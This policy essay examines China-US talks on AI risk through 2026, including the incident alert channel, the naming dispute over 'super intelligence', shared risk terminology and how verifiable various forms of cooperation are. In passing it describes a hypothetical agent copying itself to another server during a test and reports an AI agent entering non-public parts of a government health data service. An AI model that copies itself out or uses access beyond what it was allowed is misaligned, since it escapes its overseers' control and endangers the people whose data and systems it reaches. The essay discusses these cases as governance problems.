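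The EU resembles China in some ways more than it resembles the United States. Both favour binding rules, and both use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need attention, though for different purposes. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its developer has to assess and reduce the dangers. China's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ would determine who needs an export licence. The code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU law names four main dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's advisory framework covers much the same ground, which suggests that technical experts in the two places agree on the main dangers.

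Britain has no comparable law, but its AI Security Institute may have produced more practical contact with Chinese models than any agreement has. The institute tests open Chinese models, as it did with Kimi K3, and the Shanghai laboratory uses the institute's software. Neither requires the two governments to negotiate.

Researchers compared the risks described and the ways of governing AI recommended in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents, coding each in its original language. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. This comparison is useful for finding topics for dialogue, but it probably overstates agreement in practice, because two documents can describe the same risk when only one requires anyone to act.

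### Official talks, 2023 to September 2026

China and the United States agreed to hold government talks on AI after Xi met President Joe Biden in San Francisco in November 2023. According to state television's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance. That November in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

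The nuclear statement was easy to agree on because each side already wants humans to control its own nuclear weapons. It is also narrow, since it doesn't cover the software that informs the person who decides. Chinese state television relayed a CNN report of a case in which humans were in charge throughout but nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake. According to CNN, American forces prepared to board a merchant ship after the chatbot wrongly told an intelligence analyst that it carried nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence report and discovered that AI had helped to write it.

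The official talks then lapsed for two years. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the AI policy research centre GovAI, writes that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated disputes.

In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to restart talks on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. The centre on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the meeting had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries (CGAIG, 2026).

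In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. She doesn't expect talks to end the rivalry, but in the Chinese edition of her article she says they could build technical confidence and keep the rivalry from causing a crisis. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators were more suspicious, believing that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

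The United States proposed the incident channel. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Leaving out the subject that China resents most made agreement easier. Five days after the meeting, the White House announced that China had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

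It is also uncertain whether the channel works. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television in early October that he understood it was already operating. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff it or what either side should do after receiving an alert. Officials may have exchanged contact details by October without settling anything else.

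### "Super intelligence"

The two governments describe the talks differently. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". When journalists asked about this on 26 September, a ministry spokesman said China attached importance to the American position and respected the wording, according to the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*. Respecting the wording doesn't mean adopting it, and Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" in its account of the November meeting.

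Trump made the name official with an executive order on 29 September. He objects to "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. The disagreement could matter later because safety researchers use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people. If the two governments ever agree in writing to report "SI incidents", one of them could argue that an incident involving an ordinary AI agent in a hospital's computers doesn't count.

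### Liu Chong's shared terms

To deal with this kind of problem, Liu Chong proposed at the end of September that China and the United States agree on a common language for AI risk before they negotiate rules. Liu directs research on technology and strategy at CICIR, the State Security Ministry's think tank. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), a South Korean report that relays the South China Morning Post, summarises his argument.

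Liu thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to fix a clear line between safe and dangerous. He therefore prefers a system in which the response grows with the risk to a set of abstract red lines. China and the United States wouldn't have to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy. But their governments, companies and researchers would need common answers to questions such as these:

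- How much can an AI system do by itself before its autonomy is dangerous?
- Which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a security incident?
- When should a developer slow or stop training because the risk has grown?

If an agent copied itself to another server during a test, a red line against self-copying would treat this as a violation wherever the copy went. Under a graded system, if the second server belonged to the same company, the developer might only have to record the event. The developer might have to tell its government if the copy reached someone else's server, and the two governments might have to talk if that server was in the other country.

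This flexibility is also the weakness of Liu's plan. A government that wants to protect its leading company can nearly always argue for a lower grade, while a red line is harder to dispute. Scientists such as Andrew Yao have called for red lines in joint statements with Western colleagues. Those lines need definitions too, so Liu's common language would be useful under either approach. His question about when to stop training also comes close to asking for a red line. It is surprising that a scholar at this institution even raised the possibility of stopping, given how Chinese newspapers had reacted to Amodei two weeks earlier.

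Parts of the proposal serve China's interests. Liu wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed. Chinese developers publish their weights more often, but few publish safety results. He also wants mature safety tools to become public goods, which would help Chinese companies that have spent less on them.

Unofficial work on common terms has already begun. According to CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), the Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 meetings on AI and international security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on terminology. In Track II talks like these, scholars and former officials explore what governments might later discuss. The talks give officials a draft glossary to start from, but neither government has to use it in an emergency.

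### What Shenzhen produced

In a speech on 10 November, before that month's dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither subject and referred only to AI's risks and benefits.

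Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November, and AI had to compete with trade, Taiwan and Iran for their time. Afterwards the two sides described different results:

| Account | What it says about AI |
|---|---|
| Xinhua, 19 November | Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control |
| Bessent, 20 November | Both leaders agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made by AI |
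| Trump, 20 November | Both leaders agreed to "joint guardrails" |

Trump's announcement would be the biggest change if it led to anything, because in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Both governments had planned a session of the dialogue for that month, but none of the three accounts mentions one.

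Bessent also said that competition wouldn't affect the military agreement. In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Beijing has a similar complaint about Anthropic's Mythos. Each government therefore wants the other's help against hacking by AI while treating the other's AI as a source of it.

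Xi and Trump should next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could use it to announce staff and a threshold for the incident channel, which would be more useful than another promise about human control. But according to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

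### How much trust does each kind of cooperation need?

An essay on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, argues that shared fears about AI rarely lead to cooperation because each side first asks whether a proposal helps the other. Possible forms of cooperation can therefore be usefully sorted by what a government would lose if its partner cheated.

The United States would lose little by comparing definitions and testing methods with China. If American officials explained how they test AI agents and received only platitudes in return, they would have lost only a little time. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Sharing tests related to biological weapons would need more care, since a good test can reveal which knowledge a weapon-maker lacks.

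Preventing models from helping with weapons also requires little trust, because terrorists could use a model against either country. Each government can require domestic tests without waiting for the other. Outsiders can check the results for open-weight models, but closed models are harder to examine without the owner's help.

Warnings about incidents need somewhat more trust. The government that sends one admits that a company in its country has lost control of something, and the government that receives it has to believe the incident wasn't a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche makes this point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes. He says the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

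In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered parts of an Australian government health data service that weren't open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Paul Triolo told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely reason for an alert, so by his standard Washington would have had to call Beijing if the service had been Chinese. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, and this incident would probably not have met that standard.

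Triolo adds that each government must first make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The American federal government has no such requirement, so officials might learn about the next incident from the press. Either government could introduce a requirement without the other's consent.

Limits on publishing dangerous models would be easier to verify than most people might expect. If both countries agreed not to release the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability, everyone would see a forbidden release, and testers could measure the model's ability. But the agreement wouldn't reveal what models companies or armies kept for themselves. China would also give up more, because its companies rely more on open release.

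Limits on military AI are much harder to verify. Whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire could depend on a software setting that no satellite can see. A promise about nuclear weapons is less fragile because each side has its own strong reason to keep it. But an army could act faster if its drones didn't need human approval, so each side has reason to suspect the other of removing that requirement.

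In *超越二元论* (2025), Qi Haotian, a political scientist at Peking University, classifies relations between countries on AI by how high a risk is and how easy it is to identify. He puts military uses and critical infrastructure among the high risks, and regards technical faults as easier to identify than long-term, indirect effects. He argues that countries that rate the same risk differently also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and how much they do to protect themselves. If he is right, Chinese and American officials should start with incidents that have already happened, since both can examine the same evidence.

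A joint limit on the pace of AI development would need the most verification. Each government would have to know how much computing power the other's companies used for training, including in data centres abroad. China would also have to tell the United States, which restricts chip exports to China, how many chips it has. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommended that the two governments discuss the idea anyway, along with a definition of urgent safety concerns and shared research.
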